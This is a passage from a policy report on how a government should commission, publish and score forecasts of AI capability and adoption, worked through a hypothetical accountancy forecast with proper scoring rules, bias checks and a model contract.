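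| Adoption | What percentage of accountancy staff will work in firms that let AI complete such jobs, with people checking only a sample, in June 2030? | The statistics office's business survey, with a question added in 2027 |
| Total value | How much will the country's accountancy firms spend on AI services in 2030, in 2026 prices? | The same survey |
| National share | What percentage of that spending will become value added in the country? | Suppliers' own returns to the statistics office |

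Spending on AI is a limited measure of its value, because spending will fall if AI becomes cheap, even though accountants may then gain more from it. The owner could add a question about the hours that firms bill for a standard set of accounts. The ministry may still want to know how much richer AI has made the country, but nobody can observe what the country would be like without AI, as the German manufacturing forecast showed. The contractor can estimate this gain if the report labels it an estimate and keeps it separate from the forecasts.

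Forecasters should give three numbers for each question: one that they think the outcome has a 10 per cent chance of falling below, one with a 50 per cent chance and one with a 90 per cent chance. Multiplying the middle numbers from all four questions would be misleading, because the steps depend on each other. Suppose the forecasters think that AI is equally likely to manage 90 per cent or 50 per cent of the jobs. If it manages 90 per cent, they expect firms with 40 per cent of staff to rely on it, and if it manages 50 per cent, firms with only 10 per cent of staff. AI's share of the work could then be either of these:

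90% × 40% = 36%

50% × 10% = 5%

The average of the high- and low-capability results is 20.5 per cent. Multiplying average capability (70 per cent) by average adoption (25 per cent) gives 17.5 per cent, which is too low, and the forecasters expect neither figure to come true. The contract should therefore ask for separate adoption forecasts for high and low capability, and the report should give both results.

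The test's owner should keep the 200 jobs secret so that AI developers can't train their models on them, and should remove clients' names. It should also store the marking instructions, because changing them would change what the test measures. If the statistics office drops the survey, a referee named in the contract should decide the outcome or declare the question void.

The ministry can propose questions, since it knows which decisions it faces. The owner should choose among them and publish the proposals it rejected, with reasons. In the LSE survey of British academics, reports were about twice as likely to support a policy when the government had set the questions.

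### Who answers

The best evidence on choosing forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research teams competed to forecast hundreds of world events, such as elections and conflicts, mostly less than a year ahead. IARPA had no stake in any particular answer and paid for accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and tested ways to select them, train them and combine their forecasts.

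The Good Judgment Project found that forecasting skill persists. The best 2 per cent of volunteers in one year, whom it called superforecasters, mostly kept their lead the next year, which would not have happened if they had only been lucky. About an hour of training, in methods such as starting from how often similar events had happened before, improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. People who discussed questions in teams did better than people who worked alone.

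The project's best method of combining forecasts gave more weight to people with good records who updated their forecasts often, and then moved the average further from 50 per cent. If several people each say 70 per cent for different reasons, their evidence together justifies more confidence than any of them has alone. One way to make the adjustment is to square the odds:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1 ≈ 84%

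If all the forecasters say 70 per cent because they have read the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70. AI forecasters draw on a small number of sources, so an owner who copied this step would probably get overconfident forecasts.

The tournament's results apply only partly to AI. Most of its questions closed within months, and most concerned politics and economics. The median superforecaster missed the date of AI's gold medal in the mathematics Olympiad by five more years than the median expert did. IARPA had a separate programme for science and technology, ForeST. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues describe it as combining many experts' judgements about important milestones. ForeST paid for SciCast, a market in which people bet on scientific and technical developments.

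A panel of both AI specialists and trained forecasters is a reasonable hedge. The specialists know what the systems can do, while the forecasters are better at turning that knowledge into probabilities and often have less at stake. Many specialists have a stake in the answer, but excluding all of those who do would leave few people who know the subject, so the owner should publish each panel member's interests. The Office for Budget Responsibility publishes such a register for its senior civil servants and the committee that runs it.

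Two teams should answer the same questions without seeing each other's drafts. In budget forecasting, the gap between official and private forecasts helped predict the official error, and a gap between two AI teams would similarly be a sign that one of them may be badly wrong. Each team should list the sources that most affected its numbers, so that readers can see whether both relied on the same chart. The teams should also explain their reasoning in words. American officials told Sylak-Glassman and colleagues that they distrusted automated forecasting tools, and officials would probably distrust a bare probability too.

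### The Treasury's adjustments and the Mott MacDonald study

Both teams should start from a reference class. For more than twenty years, the British Treasury has required something similar for public projects, using figures from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald.

The Treasury commissioned Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which considered 80 projects from the previous twenty years, each worth more than £40 million, and found enough information on 50 of them. On average, conventionally procured projects exceeded their estimated capital costs by 47 per cent and took 17 per cent longer to build than planned. Projects under the Private Finance Initiative, in which companies finance and build public facilities, had a cost overrun of just 1 per cent, but the consultants measured these from a later stage of planning, when less was uncertain.

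HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* turned the results into pairs of percentages that officials add to their estimates. Officials start with the higher figure in each pair and aim to reduce it to the lower one by the time the contract is signed.

| Project type | Added to construction time | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% to 1% | 24% to 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% to 2% | 51% to 4% |
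| Standard civil engineering | 20% to 1% | 44% to 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% to 3% | 66% to 6% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 54% to 10% | 200% to 10% |

Officials reduce the allowance as they deal with specific risks. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an unusual civil engineering project has an estimated cost of £100 million, so the allowance is £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would have cost £30 million. The estimate rises to £110 million and the allowance falls to £36 million, for a total of £146 million. Under the older guidance, someone independent should also verify the evidence before officials lower the allowance. Otherwise, planners could justify lowering it until the total returned to their original figure.

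The percentages have a thin basis, since a single project greatly affected the 214 per cent average overrun for equipment and development, which became the 200 per cent in the guidance. They may also be too low for the largest schemes. An LSE blog post reports that the costs of HS2, Britain's high-speed railway, far exceeded even the adjusted upper bounds. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* page tells officials to use the generic percentages only when they lack better data. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) supplied separate figures for transport.

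The study's weakest figure is the one for benefits, an average shortfall of 2 per cent. Some business cases had not estimated any benefits, most projects had no later evaluation, and the consultants often had to rely on interviewees' opinions. The Treasury's guidance therefore has no standard correction for benefits, although overestimating them has been the most common error in technology forecasts.

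### Why the percentages transfer poorly to AI

The Treasury's percentages describe projects that governments plan and pay for, whereas AI companies set the pace of AI. The correction would also often go in the wrong direction. The experts who in 2022 forecast an Olympiad gold medal for 2030 were looking eight years ahead. Adding the 54 per cent for equipment and development projects would have given:

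2022 + 8 × 1.54 ≈ 2034

AI won the gold in 2025, so the adjustment would have increased the error from five years to nine.

Moving every date earlier by a fixed percentage would also be unwise, since some recent forecasts have predicted progress earlier than it came. A commissioner would do better to use past errors on AI capability to widen the range in both directions, with more room on the early side.

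Each step needs its own reference class. For capability, the owner can collect past forecasts of AI test scores that looked equally far ahead. For adoption, it can use records of how quickly firms took up earlier business software, which are likely to suggest slower change than AI developers expect. For value, it can use commissioned forecasts such as the one for British broadband. The owner should choose the cases before the teams start and include forecasts that proved too cautious. The teams can depart from the average of these cases but should write down why.

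Under the guidance, officials who have no data on past benefits should calculate a switching value, the point at which a proposal stops being worthwhile. Another of the Treasury's 2026 examples has benefits of £3.54 million and costs of £2.96 million, so benefits could fall about 16 per cent short before costs exceeded them. The same method works for AI dates. A ministry planning to retrain bookkeepers by 2030 can work out how early AI would have to take over their work for the programme to come too late, and how late AI would have to do so for the money to be wasted. It can then ask the forecasters for the probability of each outcome.

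### Comments, dates and headlines

The owner should publish every comment the sponsor makes. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Log of substantive contact* (2020) has twelve entries for about four months, each with the date, the people involved and the purpose. It also names the ministers, advisers and senior officials who saw a draft early. They could correct facts, but the OBR did not seek comments on its wording or conclusions. The Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Log of Contact Between SFC and Scottish Government* (2026) lists meetings with officials as well as contacts with ministers.

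Both logs record that a contact took place but omit most of what people said. For example, an entry in the British log reads "To discuss the final round forecast". For a technology forecast, the log should include each comment and the team's response. An entry might record that the ministry asked on 3 March for the forecast to show adoption beginning in 2028 instead of 2030, and that the team refused because the ministry had no new evidence. Most sponsors would hesitate to send such a request if they knew it would become public. The log should also include AI companies' comments on drafts.

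The contract should fix the publication date before anyone knows the result, so that the ministry can't delay an unwelcome forecast until after a budget or an election. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) learned on 31 July 2026 that it would publish its next forecast on 28 October, but the Chancellor, the finance minister, chose the date. Early publication can also cause trouble. Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025) records that the OBR's chair resigned within days of a forecast's early release.

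The ministry will still write its own press release, but the contract can require it to quote the owner's summary sentence unchanged, with the number and its condition together. Official fact sheets might then have given Google's estimate for Germany as "€330 billion a year if at least half of all firms use generative AI".

### Objections

A forecast of this kind costs more than a single consultancy report, but the sums are modest. Suppose each team has 15 people who work for ten days at €800 a day, and that each of the three accountants needs an hour to mark a job, at €100 an hour:

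2 × 15 × 10 × €800 = €240,000 for the forecasts

200 × 3 × €100 = €60,000 for each AI system tested

That is a small fraction of what Australia paid for its broadband study, but the expense makes sense only if a decision depends on the forecast. If the ministry would run the same retraining programme whatever AI can do in 2030, it shouldn't buy one.

An arm's-length body may know less about the industry than the ministry does. The ministry can partly make up for this by submitting written evidence, which would go into the public log. The OBR works similarly with the Treasury and the tax and welfare departments, under a published agreement about who sees which information and when. These arrangements don't give forecasters access to AI companies' unpublished results.

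Some forecasts have to stay secret, such as one about how soon AI could break into a particular power grid. The owner can still make later changes detectable by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file and the date on which it will release the text. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Once the text is released, anyone can check that it matches the code. Officials should have to justify secrecy for each question, because it is easy to classify an entire forecast, especially an embarrassing one.

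The hardest objection is that a forecast can change what it predicts. If forecasters warn that AI will soon find flaws in hospital software, and hospitals repair the software in time, the predicted attacks may never happen and the forecast will look wrong. Forecasting capability separately from harm solves part of this problem. A national warning will hardly change how many flaws the best AI system finds in a fixed set of old programs, so the capability forecast can still be checked. The owner can ask for two forecasts of harm, one that assumes hospitals get money for repairs and one that assumes they don't. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored, but the other is still useful because the difference between them is the forecasters' estimate of what the repairs would achieve.

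Adoption forecasts can be self-fulfilling, since firms may buy AI because they read in an official document that their competitors will. No rule fully prevents this, but a published range with probabilities probably puts less pressure on firms than a single large number.

### A model specification

The ministry in the accountancy example could put the following terms in its contract.

| Subject | Terms |
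|---|---|
| Owner | The national audit office owns the forecast. The economics ministry pays the full price in advance and can't withhold money because of the result. |
| Purpose | The ministry states which decision depends on the forecast and which answers would change it. |
| Questions | The audit office asks the four accountancy questions for 30 June 2030, and repeats the capability question for 30 June 2027 and 30 June 2028. It publishes the questions it rejected. |
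| Answers | Forecasters give the 10, 50 and 90 per cent points for each question, and adoption for both high and low capability. |
| Resolution | The sources in the table of questions settle the outcomes. If a source disappears, a referee named in the contract decides or voids the question. |
| Forecasters | Two teams of 15 work separately. Each includes AI specialists, accountants and people with a good forecasting record, and everyone discloses their employers, shareholdings and funders. |
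| Starting point | The audit office supplies past forecasts and their outcomes for each step. Teams explain any departure from them and list the sources that mattered most. |
| Policy | Teams forecast laws and public spending themselves and don't assume that official plans will succeed. |
| Comments | The ministry and AI companies may correct facts in writing. The audit office publishes each comment with the reply, and keeps every draft. |
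| Publication | Both teams' forecasts appear in full on 1 March 2027, with the log. |
| Headline | The ministry's announcement uses the audit office's summary sentence, which includes the range and any condition. |
| Use | If the ministry plans on a different figure, it explains why in public. |
| Scoring | The audit office chooses the scoring rule before the teams start and publishes the scores within three months of each outcome. |

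## How to score an AI capability forecast

Before the forecasters in the accountancy example start work, the audit office has to choose a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Some formulas that seem natural reward forecasters for stating something other than what they believe.

Suppose the audit office gave forecasters as many points as the percentage they had put on what happened. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance would earn 58 points on average by saying so, but 70 by claiming to be certain:

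70% × 70 + 30% × 30 = 58

70% × 100 + 30% × 0 = 70

*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, lists this "linear" score among the flawed rules still in common use.

### Yes-or-no questions

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state their true beliefs, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which uses only the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both.

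Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Suppose two teams forecast whether any AI system on public sale on 30 June 2027 will complete at least half of the audit office's 200 bookkeeping jobs. Team A gives a probability of 80 per cent and Team B gives 55 per cent.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
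|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Team B, 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Baseline, always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If Team A believes 80 per cent, its expected Brier score is 0.16. Claiming certainty would raise that to 0.20, and hedging at 55 per cent would raise it to 0.22. The score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. If Team B's forecast of 55 per cent was the true chance, Team A would still score better 55 per cent of the time.

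The Brier and logarithmic scores treat confident mistakes differently. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the mathematics Olympiad when it did, and experts 8.6 per cent. Their Brier scores on that question would be 0.95 and 0.84, which look similarly bad because the worst possible score is 1. Their logarithmic scores would be 3.8 and 2.5, which differ much more clearly because the experts had thought the event nearly four times as likely.

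A ministry that worries about rare, dangerous capabilities has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score, which separates a forecaster who gave a disaster one chance in ten from one who gave it one in a thousand. But it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0 per cent and was wrong. The organisers of an American flu-forecasting contest therefore capped the penalty, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the cap made the rule improper. The audit office could instead accept only answers between 1 and 99 per cent.

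Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how much data there is. An official who chose the rule after seeing the outcomes could therefore also choose which forecaster ranked first.

### Amounts and dates

For amounts, the teams give their 10, 50 and 90 per cent points. The interval score uses the outer two, the lower end l and the upper end u:

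Interval score = (u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range)

Here α is the probability that the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the range, in this case 20 per cent, so each point by which the outcome misses the range carries a penalty of ten. A narrow range scores well if it contains the outcome and badly if it doesn't.

Suppose the teams also forecast what percentage of the 200 jobs the best system will complete, and it completes 75%. Team A's three numbers were 45%, 60% and 70%, and Team B's were 35%, 52% and 90%.

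Team A: (70 − 45) + 10 × (75 − 70) = 75

Team B: 90 − 35 = 55

Team B wins, but the interval score ignores the middle number, where Team A was closer. The quantile score covers all three. For each number q, with probability t of the outcome falling below it, the penalty depends on which side the outcome y lands:

If y is above q: 2 × t × (y − q)

If y is below q: 2 × (1 − t) × (q − y)

For the 90 per cent number, the penalty for each point between the forecast and the outcome is 1.8 if the outcome is higher and 0.2 if it is lower. A forecaster who raises an honest number by one point expects to add 0.2 to the penalty nine times in ten and remove 1.8 one time in ten. These balance, so forecasters gain nothing by moving the number away from their honest answer.

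Team A: (0.2 × 30 + 1 × 15 + 1.8 × 5) ÷ 3 = 10

Team B: (0.2 × 40 + 1 × 23 + 0.2 × 15) ÷ 3 ≈ 11.3

Now Team A wins narrowly. The quantile score suits the contract better because the contract requires all three numbers. For sums of money, the office should first convert forecasts and outcomes to logarithms, so one large market doesn't outweigh the rest. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proved that the score stays proper on any increasing scale. Dates work the same way, measured in years.

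### Comparing with a baseline

A score of 10 means little by itself. Suppose the audit office also tests older systems, and the best one from mid-2025 completes 15 per cent of the jobs and the best from mid-2026 completes 30. A straight line gives 45 per cent for mid-2027. If the method's past errors suggest a range from 30 to 60, the baseline scores:

(0.2 × 45 + 1 × 30 + 1.8 × 15) ÷ 3 = 22

Forecasters often fail to beat simple rules. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts on 38 questions with two such rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of their forecasts did better, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or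 slow-moving quantities, which favours simple rules, so forecasters may do better against them on AI questions.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which reward forecasters for the ratio between their score and the baseline's, are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. If the baseline says 10 per cent, its Brier score is 0.81 when the event happens and 0.01 when it doesn't. Dividing by those numbers means that the same error counts 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen, so a forecaster who believed 30 per cent would do best to say about half a per cent. Subtracting the baseline's score avoids this problem, because forecasters can't change the amount subtracted.

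### Measuring the lean

An accuracy score, like a success rate, can hide a consistent lean. For amounts, the most useful signed error is a logarithm:

Signed error = ln(forecast ÷ outcome)

The signed error is the natural log of the forecast divided by the outcome, so a forecast of double the outcome scores +0.69 and a forecast of half scores −0.69. A team that always forecasts double the outcome averages +0.69, while a team that forecasts double and half equally often averages zero, although its errors are equally large in ratio terms. Subtracting the outcome from the forecast would show a bias even when the ratios balance. For a €100 million market, forecasts of €200 million and €50 million have errors of +€100 million and −€50 million, which average +€25 million. The German forecast of Level 3 car sales was at least 45 times the outcome, a signed error of at least +3.8.

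The audit office should reverse the sign of the error for forecasts of costs and dates, so that a positive error always means that the forecasters expected more progress than occurred. Otherwise, two forecasts that were both too optimistic can have errors with opposite signs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million, a signed error of +3.5. The same group expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50, an error of −0.5.

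The logarithm fails when the outcome is zero, as it was or nearly was for British self-driving car sales in 2025. Market share in percentage points is a reasonable substitute. For forecasts given as ranges, Bracher and colleagues split the penalties into those for overestimates and those for underestimates, which shows whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low without a separate calculation.

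### Could the lean be chance?

The simplest check is a sign test, which counts errors in each direction and ignores their size. An unbiased forecaster should be too optimistic about half the time. The probability that eight forecasts out of eight are too optimistic by luck is:

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.4%

There are 28 ways for exactly six of the eight to be too optimistic, eight ways for seven, and one way for all eight. So the probability of six or more is:

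(28 + 8 + 1) ÷ 256 ≈ 14%

Of the eleven cases compared earlier in this report, nine had an error in a clear or probable direction, and seven of those were too optimistic. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least seven out of nine would be too optimistic about 9 per cent of the time. But the two British vehicle forecasts share most of their authors and missed for the same reason. Counting them as one leaves six out of eight, and chance would produce at least that many about 14 per cent of the time. That is not strong evidence of a lean, though eight out of eight would be.

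Linked forecasts always count for less than their number. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation r, their mean is about as reliable as the mean of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Eight forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. AI evidence has the same weakness. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, 52 of the 71 measurements came from METR's time-horizon programme, so the whole set was more concentrated than if two sources had contributed equally. An audit office that scores four questions from one accountancy study should count the study once in a sign test, and decide on such groupings before the outcomes are known.

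### Events that have not happened yet

If a forecaster expected an event in 2027 and it hasn't happened by 2029, the forecast can already be scored as wrong by at least two years. The audit office can avoid disputes about this by asking for probabilities at several dates. Suppose a team gives AI a 20 per cent chance of completing 90 per cent of the jobs by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2028 and 80 per cent by mid-2029. If no system has done so by mid-2028, the first two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.25, and the mid-2029 forecast can't be scored yet. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard score for whole distributions, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold.

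Scoring questions as soon as they resolve creates a less obvious bias. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as "yes" in 2027 but can't resolve as "no" until 2030. An average taken before 2030 would therefore include only events that happened, which would favor forecasters who gave everything a high probability. The office should wait for each question's deadline before including it in the average, even if the answer is already known.

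### Conditions that were not met

Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition isn't met, but the audit office can still score a forecast of whether the condition will be met. The American fusion planners set out five possible budgets without saying how likely each was. They didn't get the money for a reactor in 1998, so if they had put the chance of getting it at 60 per cent, their Brier score would have been 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

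Forecasters who expect a condition not to be met can also say anything about what would follow from it, because nobody will check. In the hospital repair example, the government could fund a randomly chosen half of the hospitals first. Evaluators could then check the forecasts with and without the money against outcomes.

### Tests that go out of date

METR has revised its time-horizon test from version 1.0 to 1.1, and seven systems have results on both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* estimates that a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.6. A correct forecast of an eightfold rise on the old version would therefore look too low if scored on the new one, where the same progress would be about a twelvefold rise.

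The contract should therefore require the office to run the old and new tests on the same systems before it retires the old one. Seven systems are too few for a precise conversion between old and new scores. The audit estimates that it would take about 31 to detect a 10 per cent difference in how the two versions of METR's test scale. For the bookkeeping test, the office should also keep every system's answers so that a later panel of accountants can mark old and new answers together.

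Voiding a forecast question because AI has mastered the test it relies on biases the record. It removes the cases of fastest progress and makes cautious forecasters look better. If every leading system scores 99 per cent on a test, the question of whether AI would reach 90 per cent should be resolved as yes.

### Value with other causes

No scoring rule works for a forecast like the €31.8 billion for German manufacturing, so the audit office should score adoption and spending instead of the national gain. It can still use an experiment to test part of the reasoning behind the forecast. If a random half of 300 volunteer accountancy firms got an AI system a year before the rest, the difference in hours billed per client would measure its effect in those firms, and the teams could forecast that difference. The result would show whether the assumed gain per firm was realistic, but not how much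 the whole country gained.

### Ranges without probabilities

Classical scoring rules apply to forecasters who can express their beliefs as probabilities, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains. Most government scenarios don't, so scoring them requires an assumption. The British vehicle forecast of 2017, which Connected Places Catapult later updated, had low and high cases for 2025 of 7,000 and 1.51 million cars and vans. The contractors described the world scenarios behind them as "the boundaries of reasonable probability". Suppose this meant a 90 per cent chance that sales would fall between them, and that actual sales were zero. The interval score is:

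(1,510,000 − 7,000) + 20 × 7,000 = 1,643,000

More than nine tenths of the penalty comes from the width of the range, so the assumed probability matters little. Reading the range as a 50 per cent interval would lower the score only to 1,531,000. A forecaster who had expected almost no change and given a range of 0 to 10,000 would have scored 10,000.

Scoring a forecast also requires a reliable source for the outcome. CCAV's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a consultation paper from the unit that sponsored the forecast, cites a 2022 survey in which 52 per cent of British car owners wrongly believed they could already buy a car that drives itself. The government's official list of vehicles that can lawfully drive themselves is a much better criterion than a survey of owners, which would have counted many cars that cannot drive themselves.

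### A scoring calendar

The teams also need short-range questions to build a track record before 2030. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, giving more weight to the forecasters who do best. A recent tournament for AI forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus opened and settled its questions within four months.

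For the accountancy forecast, the audit office could ask 20 short-term questions every six months. The questions might cover the score on the next bookkeeping test, the lowest price at which a system passes it, METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year, and the share of firms that tell the statistics office they use AI.

| Date | New forecasts | Scores published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | the 2030 questions, and the first 20 short-range questions | none |
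| 30 September 2027 | 20 more short-range questions | bookkeeping test of June 2027 |
| 31 March 2028 | 20 more | first short-range set, settled by December 2027 |
| 30 September 2028 | 20 more | bookkeeping test of June 2028, and the second short-range set |
| Every six months to 2030 | 20 more | the set that has just settled |
| 30 September 2030 | none | bookkeeping test of June 2030 |
| 2031 | none | adoption, spending and national share, once the statistics office has the figures |

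Twenty questions can reveal only a large difference between teams. If two teams are equally good, one or the other will be closer on at least 15 of 20 independent questions about 4 per cent of the time, and the questions won't be fully independent. The record will be more useful after two years.

The audit office should calculate the scores and publish them with every forecast, outcome and formula, so that anyone can repeat the calculations. A university statistician should check the results, because the office also owns the forecast and good scores would reflect well on it. Neither the ministry nor the teams should take part in the scoring or the check.

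### What scores should change

The obvious way to use scores is to pay for them, but a modest bonus has little effect on honesty. Suppose each team gets €20,000 × (1 − its average Brier score). A team that believes 80 per cent on every question but says 95, to please the ministry, expects to lose only:

€20,000 × (0.95 − 0.80)² = €450

In the earlier costing, each team's contract was worth €120,000. If pleasing the ministry raised a team's chance of winning the next contract by one percentage point, the team would gain €1,200 in expected revenue. The team therefore gains by shading its forecast, even though the scoring rule is proper. So the audit office should award later contracts itself and take past scores into account.

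Giving the next contract to whoever scores best would reward teams for making forecasts they don't believe. Suppose ten teams all believe an event has a 30 per cent chance. If all of them say so, each has a one in ten chance of winning the tie. A team that says 29 per cent while the others stay at 30 wins outright whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70 per cent of the time. In a larger contest, teams would gain by making forecasts that stand out. It would be safer to give the scores a fixed share of the marks in the next tender, perhaps 40 per cent, on a sliding scale and over at least 40 questions. Teams would still be competing, but one lucky gamble would count for less. New bidders could start with the baseline's score, so that a lack of record doesn't shut them out.

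Forecasters can also game the process in ways that have nothing to do with the formula:

- They can copy each other. In the Metaculus tournament, the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems competing against them.
- They can look up the answer. *ForecastBench*, a test for AI forecasting systems, contains only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due.
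- They can influence the outcome. A panel member who works for an AI company may know that it will release a model on 1 July, a day after the test, or may even have a say in the date.

Lenient scoring is also a risk. The American flu contest used to count probability placed close to the outcome as if it had been exactly right. This made the score easier for officials to interpret but improper, meaning that forecasters could expect to score better by reporting probabilities they didn't believe. The audit office also should not pay teams for a low average signed error, because a team whose forecasts had been too high for a year could cancel the error by deliberately forecasting too low. It should publish each team's average signed error so that readers can adjust for it.

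### Does short-range skill predict long-range skill?

Nobody knows yet how well a good six-month record on AI forecasts predicts accuracy over five years. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views on long-term risks. This shows that accurate forecasters disagree about the long term as much as inaccurate ones do. It doesn't show which of them will turn out to be right. The next large group of questions settles in 2030.

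There is reason to expect some connection between short-term and long-term accuracy, since both require attention to past cases and honesty about uncertainty. But a team can do well over six months by extending the current trend, while a five-year forecast depends largely on whether the trend will break. Skill also varies by subject. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across the institute's settled questions, but on four AI milestones the superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with the experts' 24.6 per cent, so a good general record would have been a poor reason to trust the superforecasters more on AI.

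So the office should keep a separate record for AI questions. It should also look at scores for each time horizon separately, as Bracher and colleagues advise, because long-range scores vary more and can dominate an average. When it combines the two teams' forecasts for 2030, it could start with equal weights and shift them to at most 60 to 40 based on the short-range record. The June 2028 bookkeeping test, 16 months after the first forecasts, will give an early sign of whether the better short-range team also does better further ahead.
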